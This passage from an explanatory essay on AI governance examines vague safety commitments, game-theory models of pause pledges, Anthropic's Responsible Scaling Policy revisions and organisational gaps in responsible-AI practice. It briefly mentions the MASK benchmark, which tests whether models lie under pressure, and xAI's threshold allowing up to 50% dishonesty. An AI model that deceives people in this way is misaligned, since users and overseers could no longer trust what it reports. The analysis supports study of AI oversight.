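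But ambiguity in the commitments was only one cause of disagreement. Wang and colleagues also attribute it to differences in how much detail companies published, and one scorer may have missed a sentence that the other found. The team developed its detailed rubric while scoring and resolving disagreements, so the figure does not cleanly measure the ambiguity of either the White House's original wording or the finished rubric. Two members of one research team also probably think more alike than a company lawyer and a campaigner would, so the figure probably understates the ambiguity.

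A high rate would not have proved that the promises were clear either, because two scorers can agree that a company published nothing relevant without agreeing on what it should have done. A better test would be to give two groups of readers the same company documents, one group with the original promise and the other with a rewritten version like the one above. If readers in the second group agreed with each other much more often, the difference would be due to the wording.

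Single-author assessments provide even less information. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six arrangements for governing AI as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions. Rost acknowledges that another analyst could rate them differently, particularly at the boundary between "adequate" and "strained", and calls independent raters the most important next step. He flags the ratings he considers borderline, whereas most AI commitments don't indicate where their wording is weak.

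### Thresholds in frontier safety frameworks

The same problem affects frontier safety frameworks, where the wording may decide whether a company releases a model. Developers revise these frameworks often, so the wordings below, all from 2025, show the kinds of threshold companies have used but may not match their current rules.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as of May 2025, required stronger safeguards for a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 used a similar test for biological and chemical threats, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. "Counterfactual" here means compared with what the novices could have done without the model.

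A hypothetical trial shows how much depends on the words "significantly" and "meaningful". Novices plan the steps for making a dangerous pathogen. Those with only a search engine get 20% of the steps right, and those who also have the model get 35%. The developer could accurately describe this as a gain of 15 percentage points or an improvement of 75%, but whether the help was significant depends on which steps the novices got right, whether they could carry them out in a laboratory, and how much additional risk the developer will accept. A threshold that could settle the question would specify, before the trial began, the participants, the tasks and the smallest gain that triggers safeguards.

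Other thresholds contain numbers. One of OpenAI's tests for dangerous self-improvement was whether a model produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. The speed is measurable in principle, but someone has to decide what counts as a generation, and the result would come months after the acceleration began. In August 2025 xAI set a target of answering fewer than 5% of restricted queries in its tests. It also set a maximum dishonesty rate of 50% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. Readers could easily agree on whether a model had met either target, but a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would meet the second.

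A measurable threshold is not necessarily a better safeguard than a vague one, and what the company does after testing a model may matter more. In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its vaguely defined threshold, but it applied its stricter safeguards because it could not rule that out. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI had measurable thresholds but no procedure connecting a breach to a deployment decision.

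Anthropic's own staff still decided how much doubt was enough. A company under more pressure to launch could conclude from the same wording that its model offered only modest help, and outsiders would have little basis to dispute that.

### The Dumfries House Principles

Ten principles launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026 are at the broad end of the range. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), King Charles III had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland that September to see whether they could support a common set of principles. The foundation, a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations, then ran confidential discussions on the text. Participants came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other organisations.

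Most of the headline principles would be hard to oppose. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "The benefits of AI and its burdens should be shared fairly". *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, quotes another, that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design".

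The participants had already expressed different ideas of prudence. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with national governments, said at the launch that safety should set "the pace of progress". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued in September that each company was responsible for deploying AI safely and that a coordinated pause was not the answer, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). Both positions fit "prudence at the frontier". If a dangerous model were a month from release, Osborne's wording would suggest delaying it, while Huang's would leave the decision to its developer.

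The text is more specific than the headlines. Thesis9, citing Politico, reports that it supports a right of appeal to a human against the gravest decisions involving AI, for instance in health or justice. Freedom Bunker describes a principle that humans must continue to make decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or liberty, and must make them with real deliberation. Both could become decidable criteria with a few additions. The right of appeal already has an action, but it still needs an actor, since the duty could fall on the developer, the hospital using the system or the government that funds the hospital. It also needs a date and evidence, such as how many people appealed and how many decisions changed.

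No one is required to provide such evidence. The foundation states that its aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system", and Thesis9 reports that no body checks whether companies follow the principles. Freedom Bunker adds that companies have no duty to report on them and that none has formally signed, although the BBC described the companies as having agreed to them. Thesis9 and Freedom Bunker are small sites, and Freedom Bunker is openly sceptical of the exercise, but their accounts are consistent with the foundation's description. If there are no formal signatories, it is unclear even which companies to check. Wang and colleagues at least had a list of 16 companies that had made the promises they examined.

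### The case for leaving things vague

Matland partly defended vague wording, arguing that clearer goals can produce more conflict and that ambiguity sometimes lets parties adopt a policy they would otherwise reject. The people at Dumfries House represented governments, universities, charities and competing companies, and perhaps none of them would have supported a text with numerical limits. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis praised the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values, as Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports. On this view, companies first have to agree on what they are trying to protect, and detailed rules can follow.

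A precise commitment can also lock in the wrong detail. The King said the principles could never be "the final word on a subject that is evolving so rapidly", according to LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*. In one small example, the White House changed the threshold in its commitments from the best models then available to each company's own best when more companies signed. A vaguer scope might have needed no correction. But the correction took about two months and one sentence, which suggests that revising a precise commitment need not be difficult.

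The third argument is that people game precise targets. A company could game the rewritten promise about trust and safety teams by appointing a compliant head, and a developer that knows which benchmark will decide a release can train its model to do well on it. But a company can also exploit a vague target by choosing the reading that requires the least work. If the target is precise, an outsider can at least describe the trick and propose a better rule.

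These arguments work best when vagueness is temporary, so it matters who will supply the missing detail and by when. Nobody had that task for the 2023 White House commitments. The companies interpreted the commitments themselves, and academic researchers produced the first comprehensive set of criteria, scoring evidence from as late as 17 months after the first signatures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches. But without someone to compare those approaches, companies had little opportunity to learn from one another.

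The 2024 Seoul commitments set a clearer goal by giving signatories until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish their own thresholds. However, this meant that companies wrote the thresholds that would restrict them, which may be why so many of the thresholds depend on words like "significantly". The 2026 White House accord also has dated milestones.

The Dumfries House Principles have willing supporters, but no one has been given responsibility for carrying them out. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said it was up to engineers to put the principles into practice, which meant being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. The foundation promised to keep supporting international efforts. Stuart Russell, president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, was also pleased with the principles, but Infobae's *Google,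 Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) reports that he told the BBC companies could not go on deciding alone.

The text leaves its strictest limits, on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems, to a future international agreement. The nearest available date for one is November 2027, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders of the G20 group of major economies to ratify a global agreement on AI in Manchester. The G20 process is separate, and its governments have no obligation to use the principles. Burnham has warned that waiting until the summit would be too slow, according to a Politico report relayed by Thesis9.

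## Costly commitments and competition

A company may know exactly what it has promised and still decide that keeping the promise costs too much. When a developer first promises to pause if its models become too dangerous, it gives up very little, because no such model exists yet. The cost comes later, when the developer has trained the model, customers are waiting for it and a rival is about to release its own. A pause then means immediate lost sales and idle computers, and the developer bears the whole cost. The benefit, as with other preventive measures, is uncertain and delayed, and most of it goes to people who are not the developer's customers. Competition makes this worse, because a pause costs a developer much more if its rivals keep going.

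### A game with two firms

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each promised to hold back every new model for several months of safety tests. The table gives invented scores for how well each developer does over one period, counting its profits and any benefit from a safer industry.

| | B keeps the delay | B drops the delay |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the delay** | A scores 3, B scores 3 | A scores 0, B scores 4 |
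| **A drops the delay** | A scores 4, B scores 0 | A scores 1, B scores 1 |

If B keeps its promise, A scores 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping it, since A can sell its model while B is still testing. If B drops its promise, A scores 0 by keeping its own and 1 by dropping it. A scores higher by dropping its promise whatever B does, so game theorists say that dropping "dominates" keeping. B faces the same scores, so both firms drop their promises and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each by keeping them.

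*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) applies the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of why people fail to cooperate, to AI development. It cites Dawes (1980), who found that such dilemmas persist even when everyone involved understands the collective harm.

The result can change if each firm responds to what the other does. Suppose both firms start by keeping the delay, and each will drop its own as soon as it discovers that the other has. A breaks its promise at the start of the period, and B takes a fraction *t* of the period to find out. A scores at a rate of 4 until then and at a rate of 1 for the rest:

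4*t* + 1(1 − *t*) = 1 + 3*t*

Keeping the promise would have given A a score of 3. Breaking it gives A a score of 1 + 3*t*, where *t* is the fraction of the period before B finds out, so A gains only if *t* exceeds 2/3. In a twelve-month period, B would have to remain unaware for more than eight months. If B finds out after three months, A scores 1.75, which is less than it would have scored by keeping the promise.

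That threshold depends on how much a firm gains by going first. If the first release captures most of the market, so that being the only firm to drop the delay is worth 7 instead of 4, A's score becomes 1 + 6*t*. A then gains by breaking the promise once *t* exceeds 1/3, or four months. Firms therefore have to detect each other's breaches faster when the gain from going first is larger.

A firm can also time its breach. If B needs three months to notice and A waits until the last three months of the year, B can't respond before the period ends. A scores at a rate of 3 for nine months and 4 for three months, an average of 3.25. The threat of a response then deters A only if both firms expect to compete again and care how they do in later periods. Dasdan argues that AI development does not meet similar conditions from the theory of repeated games, which require players to be patient, keep playing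 indefinitely and be able to observe each other's actions. A developer that expects the next model to decide the race has little reason to worry about later periods.

Rivals can detect some broken promises more quickly than others. Anyone can see that a competitor has released a model early, but without outside verification it is much harder to see that it cut its tests from three months to three weeks, or that its staff are already using an untested model internally.

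The game leaves out a good deal. There are more than two frontier developers, and each additional one reduces what any single firm's restraint can achieve. Their positions also differ, so a leader with a six-month head start could accept a three-month delay and still release first. Real firms can shorten a delay instead of dropping it, and they can negotiate with each other. They may lose staff, customers or the goodwill of regulators if they break a promise. The scores also leave out the public, which faces two undertested models instead of one when B responds to A's breach by dropping its own delay.

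Dasdan goes further than this simple game allows, claiming that coordinating the governance of transformative AI is orders of magnitude harder than coordinating on nuclear weapons. His claim rests on an index he devised himself, in a preliminary working paper. He also cites Elinor Ostrom's finding that small groups can protect a shared resource if they can monitor each other and impose graduated penalties. There are few frontier developers, so they meet at least the condition on size.

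### Anthropic's original pledge

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, and required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

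Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for their level. To determine when a pause was needed, staff would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods, and every three months after that to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. They would design the tests to give a warning before the model became dangerous.

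If a model triggered the warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, it would not resume training until it had defined the next level and put that level's security measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would immediately lock down its weights, and senior executives would decide whether the danger was great enough to justify deleting them.

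Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep access to the models they already had. It expected its level 3 commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two.

Anthropic's commitments applied regardless of what its competitors did. The company measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, and said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom". The exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help with defence. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only after consulting governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

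In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said it was adopting its protocols "unilaterally" and called the pause commitment perhaps their "most notable aspect". Its public announcement of the policy was a little softer, saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. The difference mattered later, when people argued over how firm the pledge had ever been.

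### Changes as level 3 approached

Anthropic revised several requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy before it had to meet them. In October 2024, version 2.0 lengthened the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six. In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped the promise to define tests for level 4 before training a level 3 model. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 removed "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that level 3 security had to withstand. These are staff who have continuing access to the systems that handle model weights, or who can request access. Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards that month.

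The company gave a reason for each change. It said that testing every three months had forced staff to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Dangerous capabilities did not emerge in neat levels, it said, so defining tests one level at a time added needless complexity. It also said that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks that level 3 was meant to address. These reasons may all be sound, but when a company relaxes a requirement days or weeks before it has to meet it, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the change improved the rule or just made it easier to meet.

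By its second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also allowed for competitors' actions. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that this version turned the narrow emergency exception into a broader "escape clause" in a footnote. As worded in version 2.2, the clause applied if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the reasoning that its own models would add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

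Under the main text, if a model needed level 3 security, Anthropic still had to pause training of equally or more capable models until that security was in place. In the worst case it would delete a model's weights, although it expected temporary measures to make this rare.

Anthropic expected the level 3 security standard alone to require roughly 5–10% of its employees. For level 3, it also built classifiers, automated filters that check what users send to a model and what the model produces. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said the policy had led it to develop these filters and that it had implemented level 3 on its own "at reasonable costs". This is the company's own account, but it fits the view that a developer can keep a moderately expensive promise if the work doesn't stop it from releasing models.

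### Version 3.0

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides safety measures into those the company will take whatever others do and those it recommends for the whole industry. The policy states of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still commits to keeping protections at least as strong as those of level 3. Security strong enough to stop theft by hostile governments is now mostly an industry recommendation. Anthropic also promises to publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

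Two duties to delay remain. Both depend on competitors and apply to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop | How competitors affect this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for a model's level | No effect outside an "extreme emergency" |
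| 2.2, May 2025 | If it lacked the security that its next model required | It might lower the requirement if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | If it clearly led in highly capable models and could not make a strong safety case, or if its safeguards fell short of those of uniformly careful rivals | The first duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and the second applies only if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards |
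| 3.4, July 2026 | As in version 3.0, but it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | As in version 3.0 |

Suppose Anthropic and one competitor are both about to finish a highly capable model, with neither clearly ahead, and the competitor's safeguards are weak. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to delay if it has a clear lead or if every competitor is taking comparable precautions. Neither condition holds here, so Anthropic is free to decide whether to delay. This is the case where stopping would hurt it most, and in the two-firm game a firm that keeps its delay in this situation scores 0.

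The new policy resembles the strategy of matching a rival's conduct, but with the opposite starting point. In the game, each firm keeps its delay until it detects a breach. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to match its competitors' safeguards only once it has "strong evidence" that all of them can make a strong case for safety. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy started with strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to lower them if others did not follow, while the new one starts lower and adds more if others do or if Anthropic is clearly ahead. If every developer waited for such evidence before strengthening its safeguards, they could all remain at the bottom score indefinitely. Anthropic keeps its existing protections while it waits, so the comparison applies only to the stronger safeguards that future models may need.

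Under a third commitment, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

Anthropic also revised its definition of a highly capable model in April 2026 and again on 8 July. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the threshold would not be crossed if overall AI progress were constant or slowing, even if the company estimated that progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without advanced AI tools. Anthropic reasons that progress might well continue at its existing pace in that case, whereas the threshold is meant to capture a sharp acceleration. It acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to put into practice. Both duties to delay depend on this definition, so a technical revision can change when Anthropic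 has to delay.

### The argument about stopping alone

Anthropic mainly argues that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen". It dropped the pledge because it expected these consequences, before competition had forced it to choose.

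Besides competition, Anthropic cites its danger thresholds, which were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a lengthy laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A developer in this position would have to make a large and certain sacrifice based on evidence that its competitors could easily dispute.

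No single company may be able to implement some of the later safeguards alone, either. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

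Williams and Freund were critical of Anthropic's policy change at first but became more favourable as they studied it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If it had kept the pledge and then used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The old policy also gave staff a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards. On balance, Williams and Freund preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep.

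Critics reply that a promise constrains very little if its maker can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else has released one first. He asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company could have written a conditional pledge from the start if it had meant one. The commenter considers the change "massive" because the original policy was presented as unconditional.

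The 2023 wording supports the commenter. Anthropic had considered what to do about less careful rivals and had made an exception only for an extreme emergency. By late 2024 the escape clause had made the pledge conditional, but it was in a footnote that readers could easily miss. Williams and Freund note that the company did not correct people who still believed the pledge was binding.

The rules for changing the policy offer limited protection against weakening it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementation, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. Until 2026, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect. Since version 3.0, it has promised only to publish them "prior to or on" the effective date, so it can announce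 a weaker rule on the day the rule takes effect.

Still, the policy did constrain Anthropic somewhat, leading it to build filters and improve security before it released a model that might need them. Williams and Freund also think the pledge made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. A public promise can influence a company even if no court would enforce it, although that influence may end when keeping the promise becomes burdensome enough.

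The claim that the world becomes less safe if one developer stops alone is harder to judge. It rests on the assumptions that this developer is more careful than those that overtake it and that its decision will not change what they or governments do. Any developer could believe that it is the more careful one. If two developers both believe this, both drop the delay, and each can say in good faith that it did so for safety.

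The argument from small additions to risk has a similar flaw. If five developers each add half a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, each can accurately call its own share small, but together they add 2.5 points. Anthropic's original policy avoided this by leaving other companies' models out of the baseline. Version 3.0 allows the argument but attaches conditions. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. If Anthropic relies partly on the argument while judging that industry-wide risk is high, it must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

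Williams and Freund suggest that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have prompted collective action. A company that gives up revenue is more convincing than one that publishes a worrying report and releases the model anyway. Whether the signal would have justified the lost competitive position depends on how long the pause lasted and who was paying attention, and neither side has strong evidence about that.

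Competition doesn't justify dropping every costly commitment. Williams and Freund propose that Anthropic guarantee minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or require board approval before deploying a model above a certain capability level. Neither would require Anthropic to wait for a rival. They add that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic appeared to be doing.

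### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

According to the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain red lines. The institute's reviewers described this as "moving goalposts", a phrase that could cover both adding an exception to a pledge and deleting the pledge entirely. It also does not establish why each company made its change.

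Imitation is one possible cause. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks since Anthropic published its first version, and say many used it as a model. They feared that others would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without also adopting its new reports. The index, published less than five months after version 3.0, lists four companies but does not show whether the other three followed Anthropic or had changed their wording earlier.

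According to the institute, industry leaders were retreating from these pledges while calling publicly for a pause. Firms in the two-firm game could sincerely do both, because each would prefer that both keep the delay and score 3, but would refuse to keep it alone and score 0. A firm that wanted credit for supporting a pause but expected never to face one would also behave this way. A firm's response to a serious offer of a joint pause would be better evidence of its motives than its public statements.

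### The stops of 2026

Some developers stopped costly work in 2026. OpenAI paused training and shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback. In the simplest version of the game, no firm holds back without an assurance that its rivals will too, so these decisions are a reason not to apply that version too literally.

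The pauses are weaker evidence that pledges to pause work, because they followed safety incidents. If a pledge had caused a pause, one would expect a test result to have crossed a threshold the company had set beforehand, and work to have resumed once the company met a stated requirement. The two duties to delay in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy depend on the company's lead and its competitors' safeguards, and neither covers a problem in a training environment. The sentence about strongly considering a pause allows the company to pause for such a problem but does not require it, so the decision looks discretionary.

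An incident can make stopping worthwhile for a developer even without a pledge. Before the incident, the harm is uncertain and would fall mostly on other people, but afterwards the developer may have to deal with investigators, worried customers and a fault that could recur the next day. Suppose a firm in the two-firm game now expects such consequences to lose it more than 1 point if it drops its delay. It would then get less than 3 if it dropped the delay alone and less than 0 if its rival did too, so keeping the delay becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

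This kind of restraint comes too late to prevent the first incident, which is what a preventive commitment is supposed to do. It may also fade as the incident recedes and the expected loss falls back below 1. A temporary pause is also easier to accept than the one Anthropic feared, because a developer can stop for a few weeks and still be near the front. A pause pledge would be much harder to keep if it meant holding back a finished, profitable model for a year because of a test result, with no incident to point to.

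## Ownership and routine inside organisations

A company that can afford a commitment and has no rival about to overtake it still has to get its own staff to do the work. The executive who announces a promise is usually not the person who carries it out. In a hypothetical company, the chief executive promises that the company will check every AI product for unfair treatment of particular groups before releasing it. She passes the job to a vice-president, who passes it to the "responsible AI" team, the industry's usual name for staff who work on the fairness, privacy, transparency and safety of AI products. The team has three people for 40 product groups, so it writes guidance and offers to help anyone who asks.

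One product manager is building a tool that ranks job applications. He reads the guidance and realises that the check needs newly labelled data and six weeks, neither of which is in his plan. His bonus depends on launching this quarter. He contacts the team two weeks before the launch, after his engineers have trained the model. The team finds that the tool ranks older applicants too low and recommends retraining it. He launches on time and puts the problem on the list for the next version.

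Nobody here opposed the promise, but it met five obstacles. No one was responsible for checking this product, no budget paid for the data, the manager's pay rewarded shipping, the review started after the main design decisions, and the team could not delay the launch. Removing one obstacle may not help much. If the team gains a veto but still hears about products only two weeks before launch, it has to block finished work whenever it finds a serious fault, and executives may soon regret giving it that power.

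### Policies without practice, and practice without results

Organisational sociologists call this kind of gap decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them. An ethics board makes a company look legitimate whether or not it improves the products. Since the structure may get in the way of the main work, managers keep the two apart by leaving goals vague and not looking closely at what staff do. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school principal who introduces a formal plan to improve education but rarely visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it.

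In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation has a policy that its staff do not follow. In means-ends decoupling, staff follow the policy, but their work has little connection to the intended result. As Ali and colleagues summarise the argument, means-ends decoupling has become more common because outsiders now demand more transparency and tend to see an ignored policy as a moral failure. It is also more likely where results are hard to measure, as in most preventive work.

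Fairness testing provides an AI example of each. Some organisations have the policy without the practice. Several studies of finance, healthcare and human resources found that organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a literature review by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026). The same review describes a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then used the ones they had picked to argue that their model was fair. They did the tests and could produce a report, but the tests gave the public little protection.

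An auditor who asks only whether staff ran the test would catch the first failure and miss the second. Asking for the last three products the test changed would be more useful. A company with no examples might have unusually good products, but its tests might also come too late or measure the wrong thing.

### What responsible-AI staff described before 2023

Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). The interviewees' work affected AI products and included some responsible-AI work. The researchers found them through referrals, and 21 were in the United States. Fourteen worked on their initiatives alone, and 11 did so as volunteers, outside their official jobs. One interviewee said that raising a responsible-AI problem led straight to the question "Whose job is this?"

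Volunteers had trouble getting credit for the work in their performance reviews. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use. Most interviewees described their organisations as reactive, with bad press the most common reason for acting.

Rakova and colleagues then presented early findings at a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 groups discussed an imaginary company with the same problems. Several groups wanted people at different levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled. Their support for a veto is unsurprising, since the attendees had chosen to come because they cared about responsible AI and would not have to run a company under that rule. A veto that nobody can overrule would let one mistaken reviewer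 stop a useful product, which may explain why companies seldom grant one.

Ali and colleagues studied what happens when a responsible-AI worker approaches a product team. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Co-workers were mostly friendly to the ethics staff, but difficulties arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money, so ethics staff sometimes tried to persuade product teams to use their own project budgets for work such as relabelling data.

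Staff reported good experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, because the product team could still change direction easily. But product teams often consulted them only after training the model. One interviewee with a background in philosophy thought early engagement would remove most of the anger over delays, and asked why teams came to ethics review so late.

Performance targets caused a different problem. Engineers who received a fairness toolkit wanted to know whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. At a company that made its money from user engagement, the burden of proof was on the person who wanted a precaution. An intern there had to look for proof that leaving a feature unrestricted would cost more than restricting it. He never saw anyone find such proof, and without it the company carried on as before. He also had three managers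 in three months because the company reorganised its teams so often.

Some staff succeeded by presenting fairness as product quality, which brought it closer to what engineers were already trying to do. Others found the job too risky. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel launches, without the seniority or protection to do it safely.

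These accounts come mostly from people whose job is to promote this work. Only four of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. One of them, a director, said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that each product group had its own standards. The researchers note that academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms, so his confidence may have been misplaced. Still, more interviews with people like him would show whether product managers ignore good advice or some of the advice is poor.

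The sample probably also leaves out some of the worst cases. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or their employers' legal advice.

### Has the pattern persisted?

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 empirical studies of people doing or affected by this work in industry, published up to August 2025. The earlier studies mostly describe individual advocates improvising, while those from 2023 onwards describe specialist jobs, established procedures for fairness testing, internal audits and oversight committees. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and in the later interviews they said AI ethics was now treated as more important.

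Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Deng and colleagues do not break this number down by year, but most of these papers must be from 2023 or later, because the review includes only 54 earlier ones. Even if all 54 reported low priority, at least 67 of the 107 later papers (63%) must have done so too. Some of those later papers will rest on interviews from a year or two before publication, and researchers may be more likely to study companies where something is wrong. But the complaint clearly continued after companies introduced formal roles and policies.

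Understaffing and short deadlines explain much of this. Practitioners told researchers that they had to fit their evaluations into product teams' timetables, which left time for only superficial tests. Startups had more difficulty than large companies because they were trying to survive and rarely had a dedicated team. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they have good access to the industry, but their employer has an interest in the subject.

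*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a study of professionals' experience of AI bias, found that women and members of racial minorities reported extra strain when their teams implicitly expected them to speak up for inclusion. If a company's precautions depend on a few people's willingness to speak up, the precautions will probably end when those people burn out or leave.

Responsible-AI staff had told Ali and colleagues that product managers held the power. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people who worked in product management, mostly in the US, the UK and Canada. The managers generally did not see themselves as the decision-makers. They upheld standards that came from above and assumed that specialist teams had dealt with the ethics. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already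 approved this." Another complained that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff".

If engineers think the product manager decides, and the product manager thinks senior management decides, a promise can pass through the whole company without anyone accepting responsibility for it. Smith and colleagues' survey suggests what gets done in these conditions:

| Practice when using generative AI | Respondents who reported it | Needs substantial company resources, according to Smith and colleagues |
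|---|---|---|
| Protecting private data | 46.9% | No |
| Taking responsible-AI training | 42.6% | Yes |
| Asking about a model's limitations | 38.3% | No |
| Documenting data or models | 30.7% | No |
| Using methods that explain a model's output | 30.4% | Yes |
| Testing for bias | 30.0% | Yes |
| Auditing AI tools | 25.4% | Yes |
| Attacking a system to find its weaknesses | 14.2% | Yes |

The practices that one person can carry out with few resources average 38.6%, and the others average 28.5%. Training fits poorly in the second group because an employee can take a course without delaying any product. Without training, that group's average falls to 25%.

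People whose companies had committed leaders, principles or a policy on generative AI were more likely to report each of these practices. Clear incentives were also associated with most of them, including audits and bias tests, but not significantly with protecting data or documenting models. This may be because employees can do the easier tasks on their own initiative but need a reward, or at least permission, for work that slows a launch.

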